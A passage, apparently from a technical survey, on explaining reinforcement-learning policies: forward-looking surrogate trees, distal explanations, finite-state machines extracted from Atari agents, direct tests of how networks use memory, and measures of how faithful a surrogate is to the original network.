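The conversion to trees would also work for a controller extracted from a neural policy, although Azeem and colleagues did not test this. Since the conversion is exact, any difference between the trees and the network would come from the extraction.

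## Surrogates that show the actions to come

Window trees and finite-state machines explain an action by what came before it. Someone who has to approve the action, such as an analyst defending a computer network, may care more about what the policy will do next.

### Trees of simulated futures

In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues run the original policy many times from the current state and merge the runs into a tree. Each node is an action, not a question, and each path from the root is a sequence of actions that the policy may take. The method needs a simulator of the environment. It has five steps:

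1. Make many copies of the current state. The root is the action that the policy chooses there.
2. Advance every copy by one step in the simulator, using the node's action. Chance events make the copies diverge.
3. Find the policy's preferred action in each copy, and create a branch for the most common one. Copies with other preferences join this branch too, and the program adds up how much value they lose by doing so.
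4. If the total loss exceeds a threshold, add a branch for the next most common action, up to a maximum number of branches.
5. Repeat from step 2 in every branch that has enough copies, until the tree reaches a depth limit.

Suppose a patient in the medical example has just tested positive, and each later test is positive with probability 0.2. With 1,000 copies, the network treats every copy now and at the next two steps, so the tree starts as a single line of three "treat" actions. At the following step, about 488 copies have had another positive test and 512 have not. A single "do not treat" branch would withhold treatment from the 488, so the tree splits in two if the threshold is low. Each node shows the probability of reaching it, the expected reward and some of the states that lead there.

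When a copy joins a branch whose action differs from the one the policy would choose, it takes the branch's action, and from then on its simulated future departs from the policy's. A higher threshold therefore gives a smaller tree but a less exact forecast.

The tree can also limit which actions the network can take. At each step the network chooses the best action among those in the tree, and when the agent reaches a leaf, the program builds a new tree. The agent therefore never leaves the displayed branches, which isn't guaranteed when the network can choose any action.

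Mern and colleagues tested the restricted policy on a task where a network decides the order in which cities start vaccinating during an epidemic. The network scored −149.8 on average and the trees −152.2, a loss of 1.6%. LIME, which fits a linear model to the policy's choices near one state, lost 23.0%, but it is a weak baseline for a task with five successive decisions. One tree showed that the network favoured starting in cities where many people could still catch the disease, rather than in the most heavily infected ones. This gave the vaccine time to work. The network still chose among the tree's branches, so the small loss shows that the tree contained good actions but doesn't measure how often its most likely path occurred.

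In a grid world, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps. When its moves always succeeded, the tree reproduced the original policy perfectly. When 10% of moves were random, the restricted policy did 4.4% worse than the original, and with 30% it did 8.0% worse. Deeper trees also looked worse, with a drop of 1.3% at a depth limit of three and 4.4% at a limit of ten. The original policy took over wherever a tree ended, so shallow trees had fewer chances to introduce errors.

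For a third task, defending a computer network against an intruder, Mern and colleagues show the top of one tree instead of reporting a score. In that tree, the policy mostly keeps scanning the same part of the network and cleans a workstation only after a scan finds malware.

Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, build a similar tree for a traffic-light controller. At each node they draw 100 actions from the network's probabilities and simulate one outcome for each distinct action, to a depth of three. The most frequent path is the plan, and a second path shows what would follow the runner-up action. In their demonstration, a stationary car blocked a lane beyond the sensors' range. The network's input looked normal, yet the summary computed from the tree included advice for the operator to intervene. The simulator contained the blocked lane, so the warning presumably came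 from the simulator rather than from anything the network had detected. Gozlan and Goldman have not yet tested the method with users.

When no simulator is available, a surrogate can learn the expected outcome at each future step from recorded transitions, as Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) show in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. For the patient who has just tested positive, the outcome could be whether treatment takes place. The probability of treatment is 1 now and at the next two steps, and 0.488 at every later step. This list of probabilities is shorter than a tree, but it doesn't show that treatments come in runs of at least three.

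### Explaining an action by what it makes possible

Sometimes the reason for an action is a later action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player builds barracks in order to train soldiers, and trains soldiers in order to attack. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues (2020) call the later action the distal action. They first asked 30 people to explain the behaviour of agents in this game. In the 240 explanations they collected, future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and the features of its situation.

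Their explanations combine three models:

- **A decision tree**, fitted to states and actions recorded while the agent was learning, predicts the agent's action from the current state. It has only as many leaves as there are actions.
- **A causal graph** shows which variables each action affects, and how these lead to reward. Training soldiers, for example, increases the size of the army, which leads to destroyed enemy units and buildings.
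- **A small recurrent network** reads the preceding states and actions and predicts the distal action.

To explain an action, the program takes the variables that the decision tree tested and keeps those on the action's causal chain. It then adds the goal and the predicted distal action. If a user asks why the agent is training a soldier instead of building barracks, the answer is that the army is below its optimal size of 18. The answer also includes that a new soldier makes an attack possible, which serves the goal of destroying the enemy's units and buildings.

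On six tasks, the decision tree predicted between 68% and 97% of the trained agents' actions. Its training data came from the period when the agents were still learning, so its predictions partly reflect earlier versions of each agent. Madumal and colleagues don't report how accurately the recurrent network predicts the distal action, even though that action is the new part of the explanation.

They then tested the explanations on 90 participants. Each participant saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II: one without explanations, one with explanations from the causal graph alone and one with distal explanations. In the battle and rescue scenarios, participants predicted the agent's next action. In the collaborative scenario, they chose their own next action to support the agent. The table gives the share of correct answers.

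| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaboration | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario. Knowing what a partner is about to do is probably most useful to someone who has to help. The gain may not come from the distal action alone, because the distal explanations also included thresholds from the decision tree, such as the optimal army size.

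Madumal and colleagues drew every causal graph by hand and acknowledge that this may be infeasible in larger domains. Saulières describes later methods that learn the graph from the agent's interactions. Explanations that refer to future actions remain rare. Of the 31 works in his survey that explain an action by its expected outcomes, he classes only one as using future actions, a system that recommends a course to students because of the courses they could take afterwards.

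### Trees that output several actions

*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) uses a tree in which every leaf gives the next ten actions, so the user sees a new ten-step plan at each step. The paper compares two ways of using these plans.

In **temporal prediction**, the agent carries out only the first action of each plan, and the other nine are a forecast for the user. Training maximizes

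L = Âₜ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + λ Σᵢ log πᵢ₊₁(aₜ | sₜ₋ᵢ), with i from 1 to 9.

The first term, which is standard in reinforcement learning, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, which Âₜ measures. In the second term, πᵢ₊₁(aₜ | sₜ₋ᵢ) is the probability of the agent's current action under the plan it made i steps ago. This term rewards plans that match what the agent later does, and λ sets the term's weight.

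In **temporal ensembling**, the agent's action is a weighted average of the actions its last ten plans proposed for the current step. Hirota and colleagues give the newest plan a weight of 26% and the oldest 2%. The averaging makes the agent follow its plans more closely but react more slowly.

They tested both methods on lane keeping, a balancing pendulum, a lunar lander, and a harder version of the lander with strong wind and random errors in the controls. Trees trained from scratch did poorly in the last task, especially with ensembling. The best trees had a warm start. Hirota and colleagues first trained a neural network that outputs plans, fitted a tree to its states and plans, and then continued training the tree by reinforcement learning. These are the average rewards on the harder lander:

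| Policy | Temporal prediction | Temporal ensembling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small neural network | 273 | 270 |
| Tree fitted to a network, no further training | 176 | 129 |
| Tree trained from scratch | 229 | 161 |
| Tree fitted to a network, then trained | 246 | 258 |

Fitting the tree to the network and then training it further works better than either step alone, probably because the fitted tree already has sensible splits and further training can correct mistakes that appear only when the tree itself acts. A tree trained from scratch has to learn useful splits and ten actions for every leaf at the same time. However, the final tree is no longer a surrogate, because nothing in the later training keeps its behavior close to the network's.

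According to Hirota and colleagues, the warm-started trees matched neural networks in three of the four tasks, with up to 80% fewer parameters. The largest reduction was on the pendulum, where the tree needs only two leaves. On the harder lander, the trees scored somewhat lower and had 24% to 33% fewer parameters. The parameter count is also a rough guide to readability. On the ordinary lander, 360 of the tree's 374 parameters belong to the formulas in its two leaves. A reader can easily see which leaf applies, but not why its formulas give a particular plan.

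The evidence that the displayed plans are accurate is thin. For one agent on the harder lander, Hirota and colleagues ran the planned actions through a model of the environment to see whether they would end in a crash or a safe landing. Of 100 test runs, 96 produced a forecast:

| Actual result | Forecast: success | Forecast: crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 50 | 29 |
| Crash | 2 | 15 |

The forecast was right in 65 runs (68%), whereas always forecasting success would have been right in 79. The plans gave warning of 15 of the 17 crashes, about seven steps ahead, but 29 of the 44 warnings were false alarms. Hirota and colleagues regard this caution as desirable in a dangerous setting. They don't report how often the planned actions matched those the agent later took, which would be the most direct measure. They also set λ to 0.005 on this task, compared with 1 on the others, so temporal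 prediction put little weight on accurate forecasts.

### A plan without a memory

The reactive policy described earlier reads the patient's last three test results from a chart. Because the patient has just tested positive, the policy will treat them now and at the next two steps, whatever the new tests show. The policy therefore has a clear plan even though it has no memory.

The method of Mern and colleagues would build the same tree for this policy as for its counterpart that stores the results in a hidden state. The tree starts from a single history and varies only what comes afterwards, so it cannot show whether a different past would have changed the action.

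An accurate forecast of a policy's actions is not evidence that the policy plans. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to predict the next five actions of several agents in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One agent, MuZero, searches through possible futures before each move. Giving the predictor the most-visited line of this search raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Another agent, IMPALA, has no planning procedure and, in this version, no recurrent layer. The researchers ran it forward in a learned model of the game and predicted its actions even more accurately than MuZero's. When they made the learned model less accurate, predictions based on simulation generally worsened more than those based on an agent's own plans.

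Some networks form plans internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a recurrent network trained on Sokoban represents its future moves, and that altering these representations changes what it does. A hidden state can therefore contain information about the future as well as the past.

A policy can also use its plans as memory if it keeps them. In temporal ensembling, each tree output depends only on the current state, but the agent averages ten plans, nine of which it made in earlier states. Two histories that end in the same state can therefore lead to different actions, so this agent has temporal dependence. The agent with temporal prediction has no temporal dependence because it makes a new plan at every step and discards the old one, though its display looks the same to the user.

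Comparing forward-looking trees built from different histories that end in the same observation can reveal a policy's memory. Patients A and B both have negative current tests, but the root of the network's tree would be "treat" for A and "do not treat" for B.

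## What surrogates and direct tests reveal about the use of past inputs

Two research groups extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks that play Pong and came to opposite conclusions. Koul and colleagues concluded that their network used no memory and chose each action from the current screen. Danesh and colleagues concluded that theirs could win without screen input by following a fixed sequence of actions. Both conclusions fit the recordings, so choosing between them requires testing the network itself.

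### Two readings of Pong

Koul and colleagues examined the minimized machines. In the smallest one for Pong, the next state depends only on which of the ten input symbols the machine receives, not on the current state, so the symbol alone determines the next action. The machines for Bowling and Freeway have only one input symbol, so they cannot respond to the screen. The Freeway network always moves up. The Bowling network plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions, which is hard to notice by watching it play. The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and the screen.

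Minimization can merge states that differ in meaning, so Danesh and colleagues kept the original machines, with their hundreds or thousands of states. They looked for decision points, which are states where different observations lead to different next states. To simplify the drawings without changing the machines, they drew each run of states without a decision point as a single arrow, merged parallel arrows, and unrolled loops that the machine goes through only once per visit.

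They then tested whether each decision point was necessary for the score, using a procedure they call functional pruning:

1. Remove the least used branch at a decision point.
2. Run the machine again. Wherever it would have taken the removed branch, it takes the most used one instead.
3. Restore the branch if the score falls by more than a set tolerance.
4. Repeat for the other branches and decision points.

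A machine with no decision points left is open-loop. Danesh and colleagues extracted two machines with different code sizes for each task, but for some tasks the table gives only one of them.

| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
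| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

In all seven Atari games, no decision points remained and the score did not drop. The same was true of networks trained with a newer algorithm, R2D2, including one that scored about 51,000 in Space Invaders.

The last three tasks, balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft, are not deterministic, and their machines still needed observations. In CartPole, for example, the pruned machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then switches to pushing right. Such decision points show that the current observation matters, but they do not show that the past does, because a reactive rule that pushes in the direction the pole is falling would also give a machine with one state for each push.

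In Pong, the machine reaches a decision point once per round and then follows one of three loops. Danesh and colleagues compared screens that led to different loops, using a method that attributes the difference between two screens' features to individual pixels. The screens were almost identical, but the ball starts in a very slightly different place in even and odd rounds, and the machine was responding to that. After pruning, the machine won every round using a single loop.

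Danesh and colleagues conclude that the branch is an accident of training with no strategic value, which seems right. But the branch may be what someone studying the network's memory wants to find, because an observation at the start of a round selects the actions for the rest of the round. Pruning by score discards any use of the past that does not affect the score.

### Why both readings fit

These Atari games are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same screens. A network that always picks its top-ranked action therefore plays the same game every time. Suppose the medical network likewise receives data from only one patient, whose six visits never change. Suppose also that the observation now includes the patient's temperature, which the network does not use.

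| Step | Test | Temperature (°C) | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | negative | 36.6 | do not treat |
| 2 | positive | 37.9 | treat |
| 3 | negative | 37.4 | treat |
| 4 | negative | 37.1 | treat |
| 5 | negative | 36.8 | do not treat |
| 6 | positive | 38.0 | treat |

The network follows the three-test rule, but two other rules fit equally well. An open-loop policy could treat at steps 2, 3, 4 and 6, and a reactive policy could treat whenever the temperature is above 37 °C. The step number and the observation carry the same information here, because each temperature occurs at only one step.

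One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines is almost as extreme. It has 383 states, 369 input symbols and no decision points even before pruning. Its sequence of states can be read as a fixed path that does not depend on the screen. But nearly every step has its own symbol, so the machine can also be read as selecting actions based on the screen.

Minimization changes the first reading to the second. As in the earlier example with a time stamp, it merges steps that share an action into one state, so the next state then has to depend on the observation. The minimal version of this Pong machine has three states, and all three are decision points. One Boxing machine has no decision points before minimization and 19 after it.

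Koul and colleagues correctly described the merged table, and Danesh and colleagues correctly described what is enough to obtain the score. Neither result shows what the network would do with the same screen after a different history. Testing that would require two histories of equal length that end on the same screen, but a deterministic network playing a deterministic game produces only one history of each length.

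Danesh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They agree that every deterministic game has an open-loop solution, but correctly point out that a network need not learn one and that theirs did branch on observations. Still, replaying the recorded actions in such a game would also preserve the score, so a machine without decision points is weak evidence about how the network works.

The interpretation can also change between experiments. Koul and colleagues found a single input symbol in Bowling, while the machines that Danesh and colleagues extracted for the same game had over 500. Even after minimization, those machines had 12 and 19 symbols, so they did not look open-loop. The trained networks may differ, or the autoencoders may have divided the screens differently.

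### What random starts or noise would decide

If each game of Pong began after a random number of idle steps, the same screen might occur at step 100 in one game and at step 107 in another. An open-loop network would choose its action by the step number and soon miss the ball, while a reactive network would choose the same action both times.

Random starts may not be enough to distinguish a reactive network from one with memory. Telling them apart requires the same screen to appear after different histories, for example because a few random actions changed the ball's earlier path. If the network acts differently on the same screen depending on what came before, it has temporal dependence.

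Random test results would separate the three medical rules in the same way. If 20% of tests are positive and temperatures are unrelated to them, then in the long run the best fixed schedule matches the network at 51.2% of steps, the best reactive policy at 71.2%, and the three-test rule at 100%.

The noise can be added during testing or training, and each has a drawback. If a network trained without noise fails when tested with it, the cause may be that the network followed a fixed sequence or that the screens are unfamiliar. Training with noise avoids this ambiguity but produces a different network, which may have learned to use the screen only because of the noise.

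Danesh and colleagues tried their method on randomized Atari games but got no clear result. The machines' paths overlapped a little between episodes, but most states appeared in only one. This may be because the method divides the hidden states badly, or because the networks store many action sequences and follow whichever one best matches the current screen. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) warn more generally in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* that Atari games with several stacked screens may give unrepresentative results about memory.

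### How much information the past adds

A direct test examines the original network's behaviour without fitting a simpler model first. The least intrusive kind only observes. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, estimate how much the past helps to predict an action when the current observation is already known. Let Xₜ be the observation at step t, Aₜ the action, and Zₜ the observation, action and reward together. They define

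M₀ = I(Aₜ; Xₜ)

Mᵢ = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₋ᵢ | Xₜ, Zₜ₋₁, …, Zₜ₋ᵢ₊₁).

I denotes mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. Mᵢ is therefore the information that step t − i adds to everything more recent. For a reactive policy, Mᵢ is zero for every i above 0.

These are the values for the medical network when 20% of tests are positive:

| Step added | Information about the action (bits) |
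| --- | --- |
| Current step | 0.245 |
| One step back | 0.526 |
| Two steps back | 0.228 |
| Three or more steps back | 0 |

Inputs from more than two steps back add no information, which correctly gives a memory length of 3. The split between the two past steps is less meaningful because the previous action partly reveals the test before it. If that test had been positive, the network would have treated at the previous step. Using only the tests, without past actions, gives 0.292 bits for one step back and 0.462 bits for two.

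Dann and colleagues also prove that the sum of Mᵢ over all i ≥ 1 is at most log C, where C is the smallest number of memory values with which any system could reproduce the policy. For the medical network, the sum is 0.754 bits, so C is at least 2^0.754, or about 1.7. This shows that the policy needs at least two memory values, though it actually needs three. Looking only at situations in which memory should matter sometimes tightens the bound. Including only cases where the current test is negative raises it to 0.943 bits. But a choice between two actions carries at most one bit, so the method cannot prove that this policy needs more than two values.

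The information has to be estimated from counts, and in small samples a connection can appear where none exists. Dann and colleagues therefore replace the actions with random ones, drawn in the same overall proportions, and repeat the calculation 100 times. They count an estimate as significant only if it reaches the 95th percentile of these results.

The method was applied to Deep Q-Networks for 49 Atari games, using 10,000 recorded games for each. The networks' input was limited to four screens, so they could use at most three past ones, and the amount of information they used from those three differed sharply between games.

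A positive value is good evidence of temporal dependence if the sample is large enough and Xₜ includes everything the network currently observes. A value of zero is much weaker evidence that there is no dependence. For the patient whose visits never change, the temperature already determines the action, so the past adds no information even though the network uses it. Large images cause a similar problem, because if every recorded screen is unique, each one appears to determine its action. Dann and colleagues suggest manipulating the observations as a next step.

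### Small changes to the memory

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) directly altered the memory of networks with a 256-unit recurrent layer. At each step, they shrank the layer's memory vector by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They found no clear pattern in Space Invaders.

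The result may not be specific to memory because, as Greydanus and colleagues point out, the network might be most sensitive to any disturbance just before contact. Blurring part of the current screen at the same moments would provide a comparison. They had already developed a blurring test and checked it on networks trained with the correct action encoded in a few pixels at the top of the screen. The test found those pixels, but they did no comparable check of the memory test.

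Changing the memory by 1% can also fail to show that it determines the action. In the earlier example, a positive test sets the recurrent memory to 0.8 and each negative test halves it. After a negative test, the network treats if the previous memory was above 0.3. Patient A had a positive test two steps ago, so the previous memory was 0.4. Shrinking it by 1% gives 0.396, and treatment continues. Treatment would stop only if the memory shrank by at least 25%. Patient B has had no positive test, so the memory is 0 and shrinking it has no effect, but the network would treat B if the memory were 0.8.

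Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, measure sensitivity to each past observation separately. Their networks assign a value Q(n, a) to each action a at the last step n under consideration. The gradient of this value with respect to an earlier observation oₜ shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter it. The share of the total that belongs to step t is

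δ(t) = Σₐ ‖∇Q(n, a) with respect to oₜ‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∇Q(n, a) with respect to oᵢ‖₁.

The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of absolute values over all pixels. Episodes differ in length, so the researchers replace the step number with a relative position τ, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The recall density is the average share at that position over m episodes:

R(τ) = (1/m) Σⱼ δⱼ(⌊τnⱼ⌋),

where nⱼ is the length of episode j and the brackets mean rounding down. A second version uses action probabilities instead of values.

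Wang and colleagues built ten games with random starts, each in a version that shows everything relevant and a version that hides some of it, and trained networks with seven kinds of memory on them. In the fully visible versions, the current screen is enough, so an ideal network would have all its recall density at the last step. But for every game and every type of memory, a substantial part fell in the first two thirds of the episode, even though the networks had a connection that bypassed the memory. They call this problem value smearing.

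The reward would not have revealed this. For example, two of the memory types had almost the same average reward in the partly hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471, because two differences between them cancelled out. One type lost 0.090 less than the other when information was hidden, but in the fully visible games its loss relative to a network without memory was 0.091 larger than the other's.

Recall density can also mislead, as the halving memory shows. For a patient with a long run of negative tests, 50% of the sensitivity belongs to the current test, 25% to the previous one and 12.5% to the one before. The remaining 12.5% falls on older tests, even though a positive result that old never changes the action. The gradient measures an effect on the network's internal score, and that effect may be too small to move the score across the treatment threshold. Summarizing the episode in thirds, as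 Wang and colleagues do, can also hide relevant memory. In an episode with nine tests, the final third groups the two past tests that matter with the current one.

Wang and colleagues also tested larger changes by adding noise to one past screen or shuffling the first few observations, then examining the networks' later choices. A single noisy screen could change the preferred action long afterwards. Shuffling also disturbed the networks, although every screen was familiar. In these cases the cause must be the memory, not the image-processing layers.

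### Erasing or replacing the history

Replacing a past event with a different one comes closest to the definition of temporal dependence. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SimpleMemVLA* with a robot policy that reads the recent past as video, up to a minute in most tasks. At a chosen decision, they changed only the earlier video, keeping the instruction, the current images and the robot's own readings the same, and ran the policy again.

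| Task | Change to the past video | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncover a red block | Hide the moment when the robot covered it | Chooses the wrong cover |
| Uncover a red block | Insert a clip in which the block goes under a different cover | Chooses the cover in the clip |
| Pick up an object a set number of times | Hide one completed pick | Counts one fewer and picks once more |
| Grasp the colour shown earlier | Replace a magenta cue with a red one | Grasps the red block |
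| Repeat a demonstrated pattern | Replace a first move forward with one to the right | Moves right |

The policy might react to hidden frames simply because they are unusual, so the researchers also hid parts of the video that had no bearing on the decision. In other tests, they replaced clips with others showing the same event, such as the block going under the same cover. The policy's choice did not change in either case. These controls make it likely that the policy was using the events and not just reacting to an edited video. However, the examples are individual decisions, so they do not show how often editing the relevant events changes the policy's choice.

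Yin and colleagues also varied the history throughout whole episodes. The robot had to find the block about 25 seconds after covering it. It succeeded with a 30-second window but failed with a 15-second window or when the frames were in random order. Setting all the time stamps to zero made no difference to this task but greatly reduced success in another, where the robot had to count button presses.

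The policy writes a one-sentence description of its current sub-task, and its motor commands depend on the hidden states behind that sentence. The sentence itself is an incomplete explanation of what the robot does. The robot still uncovered the blocks in the right order when the researchers deleted the word that named the target, but it went to a different target when they inserted the hidden states for that one.

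In *MemJev*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a robot system with a recurrent memory. One network processes the camera images and chooses the next sub-task, and a second network without memory carries it out. The first network has direct access to the last eight frames, but information from older frames reaches it only through its recurrent state. The researchers changed this state in 800 test episodes covering 16 tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

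| Condition | All tasks | Counting | Hidden objects | Recalling earlier events | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal memory | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| State rebuilt from the last eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Demonstration video left out of the state | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| Robot's own actions left out of the state | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
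| State taken from another episode of the task | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. Removing the demonstration makes imitation collapse but doesn't affect counting, which has no demonstration. When the robot's own actions are removed instead, counting collapses and imitation is unaffected. General damage to the network would probably have affected both tasks, so they seem to rely on different past events held in the state.

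The size of each drop is harder to interpret. After the first changed decision, the robot may see different things, so the current input stays fixed only for a single decision, not the whole episode. The altered states may also be unfamiliar to the network. Park and colleagues trained another version with only eight frames from the start, and it succeeded in 38.2% of episodes, compared with 26.8% when they removed the older history only during testing. Unfamiliarity, rather than missing information, may therefore account for up to 11 points of the 30-point drop, although the retrained network may also have learned to compensate.

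A test of stored memory also has to use events that the network can no longer see. Cherepanov and colleagues call the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it the correlation horizon, and compare it with the number of steps the network can read directly. If the delay is shorter, the network does not need to have stored the event. In Park and colleagues' tasks that begin with a video demonstration, the end of the video remained visible to the network for 6.4 seconds. During that time, the network chose the correct sub-task in at least 94% of decisions, with or without the robot's own actions in its state. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the video, it chose correctly in 70.6% of decisions with normal memory, 50.6% without the robot's actions and 30.6% with only the last eight frames.

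The same two interventions give different results in the medical example. Clearing the memory before each new test changes 28.8% of the network's actions, because the network then treats only when the current test is positive. If we clear the memory but replay the last k tests, including the current one, agreement with the normal actions rises with k exactly as it did for trees fitted to longer windows, but this time agreement is measured on the network itself rather than on a surrogate.

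Replacing the memory with that of another patient chosen at random changes 36.9% of the actions. The other 63.1% stay the same because the current test is positive or because both histories call for the same action. An unchanged action is therefore poor evidence that the network did not use its memory. Similar histories may also explain why, in the counting tasks, a state from another episode did less harm than clearing the state, since the other robot had probably completed a similar number of actions by the same point in the task.

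### When a surrogate and a direct test disagree

The direct tests answer different questions about the same medical network:

| Test | Result | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information from past steps | 0.526 bits from one step back, 0.228 from two | Correlation across many patients |
| Shrinking the memory by 1% | Patient A still receives treatment | Sensitivity to a small change |
| Recall density | 12.5% falls on tests too old to affect the action | Sensitivity to a small change |
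| Replacing patient A's positive test with a negative one | Treatment stops | Effect of a different history |

A surrogate fitted to recordings also relies on correlation, so it can contradict the last test when the recordings lack variety. For the patient whose visits never change, a tree may find the temperature rule and suggest that the network is reactive. Changing the positive test result at step 2 to a negative one, with the temperatures unchanged, would stop the treatment at steps 3 and 4 and show that the tree is wrong. Conversely, if a tree uses an old video frame only because it resembles the current one, changing that frame would not affect the network.

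Sometimes the surrogate describes the dependence on past inputs better than direct tests that replace one input at a time. Suppose a patient tested positive one step ago and two steps ago, and the current test is negative. Replacing either positive result alone has no effect, because the other is enough for treatment, so single replacements would suggest that neither matters. The formula F[0,2](positive) correctly includes both. Detecting the dependence directly requires replacing both results at once.

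A surrogate and a direct test can also disagree because they examine the network on different input histories. A tree fitted to normal games might show no dependence on much earlier screens, even though adding noise to one of those screens changes the network's action. Both results can be correct, because the tree describes how the network behaves in ordinary play, while the noise test shows what could happen if a camera failed.

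A surrogate can make direct tests more efficient by helping to choose which histories to compare. The four-state medical machine predicts that patients A and C will receive different actions, although both have had two or more negative tests since their last positive. Running the network on only those two histories tests the time limit. The equivalent for Pong would be two games that reach the same screen by different routes, but the deterministic version never produces such a pair on its own.

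## Testing whether a surrogate is faithful to the original network

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original network's behaviour. Suppose a surrogate of the medical network uses only the current test and the one before it. If 20% of tests are positive, the surrogate chooses the same action as the network at 87.2% of steps. But it is wrong whenever the oldest of the last three tests is the only positive one, so it doesn't show that the network's action depends on that test. Common measures of fidelity can easily hide this kind of error.

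### Agreement on single actions

The simplest measure is the share of steps at which the surrogate and the network choose the same action:

agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[π̂(hᵢ) = π(hᵢ)].

Here π(hᵢ) is the network's top-ranked action after the i-th of N histories, π̂(hᵢ) is the surrogate's action, and 1[…] is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, researchers usually report the average squared difference instead.

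High agreement may only mean that the network's actions are easy to guess. *ReShap* (2026) reports how often decision trees and two kinds of regression agree with networks trained by three algorithms. In the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, the network trained by one of these algorithms repeated a single action throughout the recorded play, so a surrogate that always gives that action would agree with it 100% of the time.

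A comparison with a trivial rule exposes such cases. If 2% of the medical tests are positive, a rule that never treats anyone agrees with the network 94.1% of the time, so the 96.1% of a tree that uses only the current test is less impressive than it looks. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes checking whether a surrogate improves on a reference predictor. For actions, a simple version is

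skill = (agreement − reference) / (1 − reference),

where "reference" is the agreement of the trivial rule. The tree's skill is 34%, and a tree that uses the last two tests has a skill of 67%.

The score also depends on which histories it is computed on. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* found that a simple model built to explain one prediction agreed with its target more closely at inputs far from the one being explained. Most of the test points were far away, so the average was a poor measure of agreement near the input being explained. The two-test surrogate of the medical network has a similar problem. When 20% of tests are positive, it scores 87.2% overall, 84% when the current test is negative, and 0% when only the oldest of the three tests is positive.

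### Action probabilities and return

Agreement ignores how strongly the network prefers its top-ranked action. One can compare the full probabilities with the total variation distance,

distance(h) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | h) − π̂(a | h)|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never give the same action. Suppose the network treats a patient with probability 51%. A surrogate that treats with probability 99% has the same top-ranked action, but the distance is 0.48. A surrogate with a probability of 49% has the opposite top-ranked action, and the distance is only 0.02.

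Agreement is the natural measure if the network always takes its top-ranked action, but comparing probabilities is better if it samples its actions. Even a perfect copy that sampled separately would match this network only half of the time. Averaging the distance over all steps has the same weakness as averaging agreement, since a large error after rare histories hardly changes the result.

One can also let the surrogate act and measure its return, the total reward of an episode. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) turns control networks into sets of if-then rules and reports the ratio of the surrogate's average return to the original network's, J(π̂)/J(π). It measures the error in the surrogate's actions separately. A smaller error did not always bring a higher return, because small deviations can add up over an episode. Balancing a double pendulum is especially sensitive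 to these deviations.

The ratio can mislead when returns are negative. In one task from Hudák and colleagues, the network's value was −48.17 and the controller's was −48.70. Dividing the controller's value by the network's gives 1.01, which looks like a small improvement although the controller did slightly worse.

A surrogate can earn the same return as the original network while behaving differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a network balances a pole with finely graded forces and holds it almost upright. The tree that imitates it also keeps the pole from falling, but it switches rapidly between a few fixed forces, so the pole swings back and forth between two angles. Someone who saw only the tree would misunderstand how the network controls the pole.

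Return is even weaker evidence of whether a surrogate reproduces the original network's use of memory. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) examined policies for teams of agents in 37 scenarios. The trained policies depended on the history in all 37, but policies with memory earned significantly more than policies without it in only 16. In the other 21, a surrogate with no memory might earn as much as the original network without reproducing any of that network's dependence on the history.

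### Whole trajectories and errors of memory

A stricter measure is the probability that the surrogate matches the network at every step of an episode:

match(T) = P(π̂(hₜ) = π(hₜ) for all t from 1 to T).

If a surrogate agrees with the original network with probability p at each step, and errors are independent, it matches the network throughout a T-step run with probability pᵀ. With 99% agreement per step, about 13% of 200-step runs match throughout. Matching 90% of them would require about 99.95% agreement per step.

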